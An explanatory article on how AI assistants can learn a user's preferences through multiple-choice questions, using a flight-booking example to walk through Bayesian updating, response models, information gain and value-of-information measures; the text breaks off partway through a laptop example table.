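# Multiple-choice questions as a way to tell AI systems what you want

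## What a multiple-choice preference protocol is

In a multiple-choice preference protocol, an AI system learns what a person wants by asking questions with fixed sets of options. After each answer, the system updates its estimate of the person's goals and uses it to choose another question or to act. Researchers call the wider activity preference elicitation. It is decades older than today's chatbots and software agents, and much of its theory comes from economics, market research and work on recommender systems.

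The AI asks questions because people's instructions leave things out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused but never thought to rule out. If the ticket is nonrefundable, the mistake is permanent. Her instruction also leaves out her preferences about night flights and cramped seats. The agent can make such mistakes without any goals of its own, just by following the instruction as worded.

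If she wrote a longer instruction instead, she would have to guess which trade-offs the available flights will involve and how many dollars an hour of waiting is worth. With a multiple-choice question, the system can look at the flights before it asks her.

### The loop

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. A reward function is the numerical goal that an AI system maximises. An agent that only minimises the fare has a clear reward function, but it differs from the traveller's utility function. The protocol is meant to reduce that difference.

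The system cannot observe her utility function, so it assigns probabilities to the utility functions she might have. These probabilities are its belief. The belief before an answer is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next question.

A small example with invented numbers shows the whole loop. Suppose the system considers three flights and three kinds of traveller, with these utilities:

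| Flight | Price-first traveller | Time-first traveller | Comfort-first traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, with a very long layover | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fastest | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Roomier seat, one easy stop | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The word "cheapest" in the request makes the price-first traveller the most likely, so we assume a prior of 60% for that type and 20% for each of the other two. Weighting each utility by its probability gives the cheapest flight an expected utility of 0.66, the fastest 0.54 and the roomier one 0.44. If the system had to act now, it would buy the cheapest flight, despite the long layover.

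Instead it asks a choice question, which the user answers by picking from a fixed option set. The question is "Which would bother you most, a higher fare, a longer journey or a cramped seat?" She picks the longer journey. The system needs a response model to use that answer, which is an assumption about how likely each kind of traveller is to pick each option. Suppose each kind picks its own main concern 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Multiplying the prior by those chances and rescaling the results to add up to one gives a posterior of 25% for price, 67% for journey time and 8% for comfort. The cheapest flight now scores 0.33 and the fastest 0.81. This one answer has changed which flight the system would buy, even though there is still a one-in-four chance under the posterior that price matters most to her. The system can buy the fastest flight, or ask again if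 another answer might improve the choice enough to justify bothering her.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, set out this loop in general form. If decision d leads to outcome s with probability Pr(s | d), its expected utility for a user with utility function u is

EU(d, u) = Σ Pr(s | d) · u(s), summed over all outcomes s.

The system averages this over its belief P and favours the decision with the highest average. When the user gives response r to question q, Bayes' rule supplies the posterior:

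P(u | r) = Pr(r | q, u) · P(u) / Pr(r | q),

where the denominator is the overall chance of that response under the current belief. Each question also carries a cost, which stands for the user's time and mental effort. The POMDP of the title is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the utility function. A question leaves it as it was and changes only the belief, while a decision ends the process and pays off according to what the user really wanted.

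The system therefore rarely needs the whole utility function. If no available itinerary includes a night flight, her feelings about night flights don't affect the booking. Some other information is relevant but would improve the decision too little to justify asking for it.

Real systems usually reduce the description of a user to a handful of weights. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, use the example of someone choosing a house to rent, with a weight of 0.7 on rent, 0.1 on distance from the centre and 0.2 on bedrooms. Three houses then score 9.99, 9.8 and 8.05. The winner is not the best on rent, which has by far the largest weight, but it makes up the difference on distance and bedrooms. The system starts without the weights, and the renter typically doesn't know them either. Each answer to "do you prefer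 this house or that one?" makes some sets of weights more plausible than others. The questions are adaptive, meaning that the system picks each one based on the earlier answers. It stops when one option is clearly best, when the likely loss is small enough, or when the user gets tired, in which case it should still be able to recommend something.

### Other ways of finding out

The traveller could instead write free-text instructions, rate each flight from 0 to 100, or talk through her wishes in an open interview. The system could also ask nothing and study her past bookings.

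Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that good input should be natural to give, informative about the person's preferences and values, and of a type that developers can use to align a system. They judged that a comment in an open text box met the first two conditions but not the third, at least with the methods of the time. That objection is weaker now that language models can turn free-form text into usable input. In Moral Graph Elicitation, presented in the post *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a language model even interviews people about their values. A fixed set of options still has the advantage that the system can list every possible answer beforehand, work out what it would do after each, and so judge whether the question is worth asking.

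Ratings carry more detail per answer than a single pick, but people use scales differently, so one person's 70 may be another's 50. Using past behaviour takes no effort from the user, but that behaviour also reflects which flights were on sale and perhaps an employer's travel budget.

Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed" and preferences that people describe "stated". A choice question falls somewhere between the two because the user chooses, but from options that the system put together, and often with no purchase at stake. Ellis and Huang point out that a written statement can in principle be as precise as its author likes, whereas a limited number of choices is compatible with many different preferences. Choices should work better than statements only where people struggle to put their preferences into words, which needs to be tested by experiment.

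### One user or many raters

Developers also use people's choices to train language models, which is easy to confuse with a multiple-choice preference protocol. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically starts with a dataset of binary or ranked choices, on which developers then fine-tune a model (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025, *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*). Conitzer and colleagues describe the basic version, in which raters see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, whose scores for responses match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores. Developers have recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI.

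The questions look alike, but the answers serve a different purpose. Suppose 70 of 100 raters pick the cheap flight with the long layover and 30 pick the fast one. A single reward model with no other information about the raters will score the cheap flight higher, and a language model that maximises the score will recommend it to everyone, including people who would prefer the fast one. Conitzer and colleagues object that this combines people's preferences implicitly, in an opaque or flawed way. In a protocol for one user, the same split is a reason to ask her which group she belongs to. The protocol also doesn't require retraining, since her answers can change the system's belief about what she wants, and therefore which flight it books.

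Still, the mathematics overlaps a good deal. The elicitation chapter of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, covers topics from estimating one person's preferences to selecting comparisons for language-model training, and says that well-chosen comparisons could cut the cost of human feedback by 80%.

### Where the method comes from

The oldest root of these protocols is decision analysis, in which an analyst helps someone make a hard choice, such as a medical one, by working out the probabilities of the outcomes and that person's utilities. The analyst can reuse the probabilities with other clients but has to work out the utilities again for each person, a process that *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013), the online posting of a 1998 paper, calls "long and tedious". A classic tool is the standard gamble. An analyst might ask a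 traveller whether she would rather have an ordinary one-stop flight for certain or a lottery that gives her the best flight with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, the one-stop flight has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where the worst flight is 0 and the best is 1. Each such question is a choice question with two options, though a strange one to ask somebody who wants a plane ticket.

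Market researchers found a more natural form in conjoint analysis, where people judge whole products that differ in several attributes at once, and the analyst infers how much each attribute is worth to them. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, trace the method to a 1964 paper on measurement theory by Luce and Tukey and a first marketing article by Green and Rao in 1971. In the 2001 paper's credit-card example, twelve attributes, such as annual price and baggage insurance, have two to six levels each, which allows 186,624 different cards. The researchers needed only 64 of them, and each respondent considered eight.

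This efficiency depends on the assumption that the utility of each attribute can be added separately. The standard model gives every level of every attribute a number, called its part-worth, and adds up the numbers to get the product's utility. For flights, this would mean that a six-hour layover lowers the traveller's utility by the same amount at noon as at three in the morning, unless the analyst adds a term for the combination of layover length and time of day.

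Respondents in early surveys ranked or rated product profiles. In the later choice-based version, they usually pick one from a set of competing products. This is closer to what shoppers do, but Green and colleagues call it a mixed blessing because a respondent may face ten or more scenarios with eight or more brands in each. Software from the 1980s already varied its paired comparisons based on earlier answers. By the time Toubia, Hauser and Simester brought this idea to choice-based surveys, the survey had become a protocol in the sense used here. Their method builds each respondent's next choice set to quickly narrow the range of part-worths that fit the answers so far.

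The track record is encouraging, with some caveats. Marriott used conjoint analysis to design its Courtyard hotels, adopted almost all of the recommendations and had over 300 Courtyards by 1990. New Jersey and New York surveyed more than 3,000 people about E-ZPass, their electronic toll system; the 1992 forecast was that 49% would use it, and seven years later 44% did. But Green and colleagues picked these cases from their own and their associates' work, so failures are unlikely to appear. A forecast of what share of drivers will buy a toll tag can also be accurate despite many wrong guesses about individual drivers, because the errors cancel out in the total, but an assistant serving one traveller doesn't benefit from this averaging.

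Research on recommender systems, which suggest products to shoppers, illustrates why the order of questions matters. In *Evaluating Example-based Search Tools* (2004), Pu and Kumar described a traveller near Geneva who has to be in Frankfurt by 3 pm. A form asks him first for a departure time, so he guesses 9 am and doesn't find the non-stop flight at noon that would have arrived in time. They argued that people partly construct their preferences while searching, which is hard to reconcile with Boutilier's assumption that the utility function stays fixed while the system asks about it. Pu and Kumar's tool showed examples and let users respond with critiques such as "less expensive". In a test with 22 people from one Swiss university, users trading one feature of an apartment against another made far fewer errors with the tool than with a sortable list, although they were not significantly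 faster.

Recent papers use the same loop in AI assistants. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the hidden quantity is a preference profile, which describes one user across many dimensions, and the assistant can ask only a fixed number of questions. It uses patterns in how preferences occur together across people. If travellers who avoid night flights also tend to dislike long layovers, the assistant can learn about both from one answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes prompts for a language model to write one clarifying question, which should settle something the task left open. The prompts contain several candidate profiles, each with a probability, and the earlier questions and answers. *GUIDE* (Tiwari and Jabarian, 2026) combines adaptive questions with a preference model built from data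 about the available options. In tests with simulated investors, the system recommended better investment portfolios within the first few questions than earlier methods did.

### Judging a protocol

One way to judge such a protocol is by how much effort it takes. The number of questions is an incomplete measure of that effort, because a single standard gamble can be harder to answer than several simple choices between flights.

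A protocol can also be judged by how well it predicts what the user wants. Ellis and Huang measure the share of a person's later choices that an AI predicts correctly. Tiwari and Jabarian measure regret, the shortfall between the recommended option and the best one available. The two measures can give different results. For example, a system may badly misjudge how much weight a traveller gives each feature of a flight and still book the right one, if that flight is best under most weights.

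The easiest test to forget is checking what the protocol leaves out. The belief in the worked example covered three kinds of traveller. Suppose this one uses a wheelchair and cannot manage a connection that involves stairs. No row or column of the table represents that, and she could not have reported it through any answer to the question. Bayes' rule cannot add this possibility later, because it multiplies the prior by the evidence, and a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero however many questions follow. Her case also involves a need, something she requires whether or not she would think to choose it. IEAI (2026), a research institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes that preferences differ in how far they reflect people's needs.

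## How one choice becomes evidence about what a person wants

When the traveller picks the fast flight, the system learns what she picked but not why. She may hate long journeys, she may have found two of the flights almost equally good, or her thumb may have slipped. The system uses its response model to weigh these explanations, so two systems with the same prior but different response models can draw quite different conclusions from the same answer.

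### Three response models

In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) use three response models. In the formulas below, u(x) is the user's utility for option x, and P(x) is the probability that she picks it.

In the error-free model, she always picks the best option:

P(x) = 1 if x has the highest utility in the option set, and 0 otherwise.

A pick from k options yields k − 1 inequalities, because the chosen option must be at least as good as each of the others. Suppose three flights differ only in fare and journey time. The cheap one costs $900 and takes 40 hours, the middle one costs $1,300 and takes 24, and the fast one costs $1,600 and takes 22. Let w be the number of dollars the traveller would pay to avoid an hour of travel. If she picks the middle flight, the system can infer a lower and an upper limit on w. She would rather pay an extra $400 than travel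 an extra 16 hours, so w is at least 25. She would also rather save $300 than arrive two hours sooner, so w is at most 150.

The system can use this range without assigning probabilities by recommending the flight with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the smallest shortfall in the worst case. Suppose a fourth flight, which wasn't in the question, costs $1,100 and takes 30 hours. If w is 25, the fourth flight is $50 better than the middle one. If w is 150, it is $700 worse. So the system should recommend the middle flight, which can never be more than $50 worse than the best of the four.

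This model cannot recover from a mistaken answer. If the traveller values an hour at $10 but taps the middle flight by accident, the system permanently rules out $10. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, note that people find it hard to assess their own utilities, especially in precise numbers. That is one reason to ask for comparisons instead of numbers, and to allow for errors in the answers.

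In the constant-error model, the user picks each inferior option with the same small probability α:

P(x) = 1 − (k − 1)α for the best option, and α for each of the others.

The previous section's example, with chances of 80%, 10% and 10%, used this model with α = 0.1. The model makes all mistakes equally likely. A traveller with utilities of 2, 1.9 and 0 for three flights would pick the second-best flight only as often as the worst, even though she likes it almost as much as the best.

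The logistic model removes this oddity by making bad mistakes rarer than small ones:

P(x) = exp(γu(x)) / Σ exp(γu(y)), summed over all options y in the set.

With γ = 1, the same traveller picks her best flight 49% of the time, the near-equal one 44% and the bad one 7%. The parameter γ controls how closely her picks follow her utilities. At γ = 0 she picks at random, and as γ grows her picks approach those of the error-free model. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, call it the rationality coefficient and write it as β. Only the product of γ and the utilities affects the probabilities, so doubling γ has the same effect as doubling every utility. A value such as γ = 1 can't be interpreted until the system has fixed a scale for the utilities.

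### The Plackett-Luce model

Much of the theory of choice questions uses the logistic model under another name. If each option gets a positive weight θ(x) = exp(γu(x)), the formula becomes

P(x) = θ(x) / Σ θ(y),

so that each option's chance of winning is its share of the total weight. This is the Plackett-Luce model. With two options it reduces to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which, as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) points out, existing methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback use.

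One way to understand the model is that the user's impression of each option is its true utility plus random noise, and she picks the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the Plackett-Luce formula exactly. With normally distributed noise, the probabilities have no such simple formula.

The model also covers rankings. The user picks a winner, removes it, picks a winner from the rest, and so on. The probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks.

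A further property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the chances of picking any two options stays the same whatever else is on the list. People do not always choose this way, but the assumption makes the arithmetic much easier. If the traveller picks one flight out of three, the system can record a pairwise win over each rejected flight and combine these wins with results from different option sets.

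### Updating the belief

Suppose there are three types of traveller, A, B and C, and three flights with the same letters. Each type values the flight with its own letter at 2 and the other two at 0. The system assigns each type a probability of 33% and uses the logistic model with γ = 1.

If the system offers all three flights, a type A traveller picks flight A with probability e² / (e² + 1 + 1), which is about 79% because e² is about 7.39. A type B or type C traveller picks flight A with probability 1 / (e² + 2), or just under 11%. Since the priors are equal, after the traveller picks flight A, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 79% that she is type A and just under 11% for each of the other types.

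Now suppose the system offers only flights A and B. A type A traveller picks A about 88% of the time and a type B traveller about 12% of the time. A type C traveller likes neither flight, so she picks A half the time. If the traveller picks A, dividing each probability by their total of 1.5 gives posteriors of 59% for type A, 8% for type B and 33% for type C. Her choice makes type A more likely and type B less likely, but it doesn't change the chance that she is type C and would have preferred the flight that wasn't offered.

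### Measuring an answer in bits

To compare the two questions, the system needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which for a belief with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p · log₂(p).

Entropy is zero when the system is certain of one type and largest when all types are equally likely. With three equally likely types, it is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy.

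The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy from the answer:

information gain = H(belief now) − Σ P(r) · H(belief after answer r), summed over all answers r.

For the three-flight question, every answer leaves a belief of about 79%, 11% and 11%, which has an entropy of 0.96 bits, so the gain is about 0.62 bits. For the pair, either answer leaves an entropy of about 1.27 bits, for a gain of 0.32 bits, about half as much. Two pair questions give slightly more information than one three-flight question, but the traveller has to answer twice. If she prefers A to B and the system next asks her to choose between A and C, the two answers together give about 0.72 bits.

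The word "expected" in the definition matters because a surprising answer can leave the system less certain than before. Suppose the system gives type A an 80% probability and each of the other two 10%. If she picks flight B, the 80-10-10 constant-error model changes these to 47% for A, 47% for B and 6% for C. But the average gain over all possible answers is never negative.

Stanford's course slides give an equivalent formula, which is often easier to use when choosing questions:

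information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the user's utility function).

The first term is the system's uncertainty about which option the user will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew her utility function, because her answers are noisy. The user can therefore easily answer a good question, but the system cannot predict her answer. If the system asked her to choose between two identical flights, it could not predict her answer, but it would learn nothing from it because she would be choosing at random.

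This formula also gives an upper limit. The second term cannot be less than zero, and the entropy of an answer with k possible values cannot exceed log₂(k). One choice question can therefore never yield more than log₂(k) bits on average. The limit is 1 bit for two options, 2 for four and 3 for eight, so each extra bit requires twice as many options. How close the system gets to the limit depends on how reliable the answers are, as the traveller's example shows for different values of γ:

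| γ | Chance of picking her favourite of three | Gain from three flights (bits) | Gain from a pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 79% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 96% | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| Error-free | 100% | 1.58 | 0.67 |

The three-flight question reaches its limit only if the traveller answers without error. The two-flight question stays below its limit of 1 bit even without errors, because a type C traveller still has to toss a coin.

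### Do more options mean fewer questions?

The traveller's example suggests that a system should offer more than two options, but *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) proves a result that seems to contradict this. The paper considers a system that repeatedly shows a user k of n items in order to find one that is nearly the best. The system must be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns an item that would beat the best one in a direct comparison with probability above 1/2 − ε.

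If the system sees only the winner of each set, the number of questions it needs in the worst case is of the order of

(n / ε²) · ln(1/δ).

The number of options, k, does not appear. Showing ten items at a time is no better in this sense than showing two.

In the hard case of Saha and Gopalan's proof, one item is slightly better than the rest, which are all equal. A larger set tests more items at once, but each item wins less often, and they show that these two effects cancel out. Showing each of 100 items once takes 50 questions in pairs, and each item wins about half the time. In sets of ten it takes ten questions, but each item wins about a tenth of the time. To find out which of two similar items is better, the system needs enough questions in which one of the two wins, and in a large set some other item usually wins.

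Rankings avoid this problem because if the user ranks her top m items instead of naming only the winner, the number of questions falls by about a factor of m, to the order of n / (mε²) · ln(1/δ). Saha and Gopalan's rough explanation is that naming a winner among k items conveys at most about log k of information, which grows slowly, while ranking the top m conveys about m times as much. In the earlier example with fares and hours, the traveller's choice of the middle flight showed that an hour was worth between $25 and $150 to her. Ranking the cheap flight second would narrow that range to between $25 and about $39, while ranking the fast one second would narrow it to between about $39 and $150.

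The same pattern holds when the system has to put all n items in order. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, found that seeing only the winner of each larger set brings essentially no improvement over asking about pairs, while seeing the top m items in order reduces the number of questions by a factor of m.

For some time, though, the theory did not show this benefit in the setting closest to language-model training, where a reward depends on a list of features with unknown weights. Intuitively, a ranking of K answers should be better than a single comparison, since it contains K(K − 1)/2 of them. But Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) report in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that earlier guarantees did not improve with longer rankings and could even get worse. Their algorithm picks the sets of answers about which it is most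 uncertain on average. If every set has K answers, the shortfall of the final policy after T rounds is at most of the order of d / √(TK), where d is the number of features, so doubling the length of the rankings improves this guarantee as much as doubling the number of rounds. The user may not save any effort, however, because ranking eight flights is more work than picking one.

The result about winners is compatible with the traveller's example for two reasons. First, a statement about the order of a number ignores constant factors, so making a question twice as informative does not change the order. Second, the theorem is about the worst case, and the traveller is a fairly easy case because she values her favourite flight far more than the others. If her favourite were worth only 0.1 more than the other two, the gain would fall to about 0.0016 bits from three flights and 0.0012 bits from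 a pair. The three-flight question would still be better, but by a much smaller ratio, and the system would need hundreds of answers either way.

In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2019) scaled the weights so that the best item has a weight of 1. They found that, with k options per question, the number of questions is proportional to the sum of the k largest weights divided by k, apart from logarithms and terms that depend on how far each item is from the best. In an easy case, with weights of 1, 0.01, 0.01 and so on, the sum stays close to 1, and larger sets reduce the number of questions by nearly a factor of k. In a hard case, with weights of 1, 0.99, 0.99 and so on, the sum is almost k and the benefit disappears. A type A traveller's weights of 1, 0.14 and 0.14 are much closer to the easy case, and give a factor of 0.57 for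 pairs and 0.42 for three flights.

These theorems also apply to far longer interactions than a flight booking. With 20 flights and ε = 0.1, n/ε² is 2,000, before multiplying by a constant and by ln(1/δ). The theorems treat each answer as an independent draw. A search engine that records clicks from many visitors may get nearly independent answers, but one traveller who sees the same flights twice will probably repeat her first answer. An assistant that can ask only five questions has to rely on a good prior and on clear differences between the options.

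Even with clear differences, adding options eventually stops helping. Suppose there are as many types of traveller as flights, each type values its own favourite at 2 and everything else at 0, and γ is 1. The information gained from offering every flight at once rises from 0.47 bits with two flights to 0.68 with five, then falls to 0.59 with ten and 0.11 with a hundred. A choice among a hundred flights could reveal up to 6.6 bits, but a traveller picks their favourite only 7% of the time. Ghosal and colleagues found something similar in simulations of a robot learning from people. When the simulated people made few errors, demonstrations were the most informative feedback, since a demonstration is in effect a choice among all possible courses of action. When they made many errors, comparisons between two courses of action were more informative, because the robot could leave out uninformative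 alternatives.

### When the system misjudges γ

So far we have assumed that γ is known, but in practice the system has to use a guess. Ghosal and colleagues found that many earlier systems either left γ out, which is the same as setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every type of feedback.

Suppose the traveller's true γ is 1 but the system uses 3. After she picks flight A from the three, the system assigns a 99.5% probability to her being type A. If its rule is to book once that probability reaches 95%, it books immediately. But a traveller with a γ of 1 picks something other than her favourite 21% of the time, so the system will be wrong about roughly one such traveller in five, rather than the one in two hundred that its probability implies.

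If the system assumes γ is 0.3 instead, it gives type A a probability of only 48% after the same pick. It needs seven matching answers to reach 95%, instead of the two it would need with the correct γ. The extra questions waste her time, but flight A is still its best guess after the first answer, and an accidental tap does much less harm.

Ghosal and colleagues proved three results that explain this asymmetry. If the person makes no mistakes, her true reward function is among those that best explain her choices, whatever γ the system assumes. The system's confidence rises with the assumed γ. If she does make a mistake, the probability of that mistake under her true reward function falls exponentially with the assumed γ, so a system that assumes a high γ comes close to ruling that function out. They advise erring on the low side when no good estimate is available. But in one of their simulations,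 comparisons were much more reliable than the default value implied, and the robot did worse because it chose the wrong type of feedback to ask for. An underestimate can therefore make the system ask poor questions even if it interprets each answer safely.

A better remedy is to estimate γ from data. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal, watched how well their choices served it, and fitted γ to the results. An airline assistant could do this by asking the traveller to choose flights for an imaginary friend who cares only about price. In simulations with logistic errors, the fitted value did almost as well as the true one. The researchers then tested seven people, who gave both comparisons and demonstrations in a simple navigation task with controls that were deliberately hard to use. Fitting γ helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people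 answered almost perfectly. This is encouraging for choice questions, but the group was tiny and the researchers had told the participants what to want. A traveller still working out her priorities may be less consistent.

Adjusting γ does not always help when the user's errors follow a different pattern from the model's. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared systems that knew which bias a simulated person had with systems that always used the logistic model, and found that using the wrong model did far more damage than switching from one bias to another. One simulated person was short-sighted and saw only the rewards a few steps ahead. When this person walked past a large reward that was out of sight, the system using the logistic model concluded that the person did not want it. Similarly, a traveller who never scrolls down to the baggage fees may seem not to mind paying them. Ghosal and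 colleagues found that fitting γ reduced the damage from short-sightedness but not from excessive optimism about what would happen.

### When none of the hypotheses is right

A worse failure occurs when none of the system's hypotheses includes what the user wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot carrying a cup. Its owner pushes the arm down because she wants the cup to stay close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses about her preferences includes distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian system will still treat the push as evidence about which of its hypotheses is correct, without allowing for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

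The same can happen to the traveller who uses a wheelchair and needs a step-free connection. Suppose the system asks her six questions, each offering a cheap, a fast and a comfortable flight, and she always picks the one with a step-free connection. If that is the cheap flight twice, the fast one twice and the comfortable one twice, the evidence cancels out and the system ends up back at 33% for each type. It then concludes that it needs to ask more questions of the same kind.

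Bobu and colleagues address this by treating γ as unknown and estimating it together with the person's goal. If no hypothesis explains her behaviour well, the estimate of γ falls, and the robot learns less from what she does instead of confidently adopting a wrong goal. In the traveller's case, suppose the system initially gives equal probability to γ = 1 and γ = 0, where γ = 0 means that its hypotheses do not explain her choices at all. After her six answers, it gives γ = 0 a probability of about 95%. This is a useful warning, but it does not show whether she is careless or has a consistent reason that the system's hypotheses leave out.

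The warning also depends on which questions the system asks. If the step-free flight is the cheapest in each of the first three questions, a system with γ = 1 will assign a 99.5% probability to her caring most about price, and its estimate of γ will rise if it is learning that too. It may then book her the cheapest flight on a route where the connection has stairs. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something outside the robot's hypotheses while her behaviour still fits one of them fairly well, and that this becomes more likely as the set of hypotheses grows richer. The problem will show only when the input is varied enough that no single hypothesis can explain all of it. The researchers tested their method on a robot arm with just a few possible goals, where such coincidences are easier to expose than in a choice among flights that differ in dozens of ways.

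## How the next question is chosen

Before asking the traveller a question, the system can work out how each possible answer to each candidate question would change its belief. It can then compare the questions by information gain, defined in the previous section, which is highest for those that most reduce its uncertainty about her utility function. But she wants a good flight, so the system could instead look for the question that would most improve the booking.

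### Information gain and the value of information

The expected value of information (EVOI) measures that improvement. If EU\*(belief) is the expected utility of the best decision available under a given belief, then

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) · EU\*(belief after answer r) − EU\*(belief now), summed over all answers r.

The result is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer. It is zero if the system would make the same decision whatever the user said.

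Take the three flights from the first section. The system gives the price-first traveller a probability of 60% and the time-first and comfort-first travellers 20% each, so it favours the cheapest flight, with an expected utility of 0.66. Suppose it also thinks there is an even chance that she minds flying at night, although none of the three is a night flight. It has three questions to choose from:

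| Question | Information gain (bits) | EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you mind a night flight?" | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Which matters more to you, a shorter journey or a roomier seat?" | 0.21 | 0 |
| "Which would bother you most, a higher fare, a longer journey or a cramped seat?" | 0.56 | 0.20 |

If she answers without error, the question about night flights yields a full bit of information, so a system that chose questions by information gain would ask it first. The system would learn something about her but still buy the same flight it would have bought without asking.

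The question about journeys and seats does concern the flights on offer, but neither answer would change the booking. Suppose time-first travellers choose the shorter journey 90% of the time, comfort-first travellers choose the roomier seat 90% of the time, and price-first travellers choose at random. If she chooses the shorter journey, the probability that she is time-first rises from 20% to 36%, but the cheapest flight still has a higher expected utility than the fastest, 0.64 to 0.62. If she chooses the seat, the cheapest flight beats the roomier one by 0.68 to 0.50. Only the question with three answers can change the booking. Under the response model from the first section, the system would buy a different flight after each answer, and its average expected utility would be 0.86 instead of 0.66.

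The two measures often agree. The previous section's example had three equally likely types of traveller, each valuing a different flight at 2 and the other two at 0, with γ = 1. Without asking anything, the system can expect a utility of 2/3 from any flight. If it offers all three, the flight the traveller picks has a 79% chance of being her favourite, which raises the expected utility to 1.57, for an EVOI of about 0.91. If it offers only two, the chance is 59% and the EVOI is about 0.51. Offering three flights also gave about twice as much information as offering two.

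Robotics researchers have found cases where the measures disagree. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a system that tries to identify every parameter wastes questions on differences that don't affect behaviour. Their method treats reward functions as equivalent if, for example, they rank all behaviours in the same order, and asks only enough questions to find the right group. It performed better than choosing questions by information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task with real data. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another example of waste, in which a system seeks precise reward values for situations it has already learned to avoid.

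Researchers can also use a decision-based measure to grade an assistant's questions objectively. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which every task is an optimisation problem with some facts known only to the user. A solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. The benchmark includes control cases in which the missing fact doesn't change the plan. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measure to language-model agents, with flight booking as one of its tests.

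Still, EVOI needs a decision to evaluate. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) notes that it does not directly cover interviews with no specific decision in view. An assistant that will book this traveller's flights for years has a similar problem. Her feelings about night flights don't matter today but may decide next month's trip, and the assistant doesn't yet know what flights will be on sale. Information gain is a reasonable substitute in such cases and has done well in tests with people. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared it with volume removal, an older method that tries to rule out as many possible reward functions as it can with each question. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method, then saw the robot behaviour that each set of answers produced. In both tasks where the researchers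 made this comparison, participants significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

A question chosen by either measure is useless if the user skips it. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) therefore adjusts information gain for the probability that people will respond. If the gain is simply multiplied by that probability, a 0.6-bit question that half of users skip scores lower than a 0.4-bit question that nearly everyone answers.

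### The best shortlist is also the best question

So far the options could be anything, including descriptions of what might bother her. Now suppose they are flights that she could book. The system can use such a set in two ways. It can treat it as a shortlist and book whichever flight she picks, or it can treat it as a question, learn from her pick and then book the best flight it knows of, which may not have been in the set. The two values of a set S are

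value as a shortlist = Σ P(she picks x) · EU(x, given that she picked x), summed over the options x in S,

value as a question = Σ P(she picks x) · EU\*(belief after she picked x), summed over the same options.

The EVOI of S is its value as a question minus the expected utility of booking without asking.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under very general assumptions, the best shortlist of a given size is also the best question of that size. The two uses therefore don't conflict, even though a good shortlist should contain flights she is likely to want, while a good question might seem to need odd or extreme flights that reveal her priorities.

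An example that Viappiani and Boutilier take from Price and Messinger helps explain why. A shop sells four laptops. Half of its customers are video editors, who care only about speed, and half are business travellers, who care only about battery life.

| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| Fairly fast | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Fairly long-lasting | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
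| Longest-lasting | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

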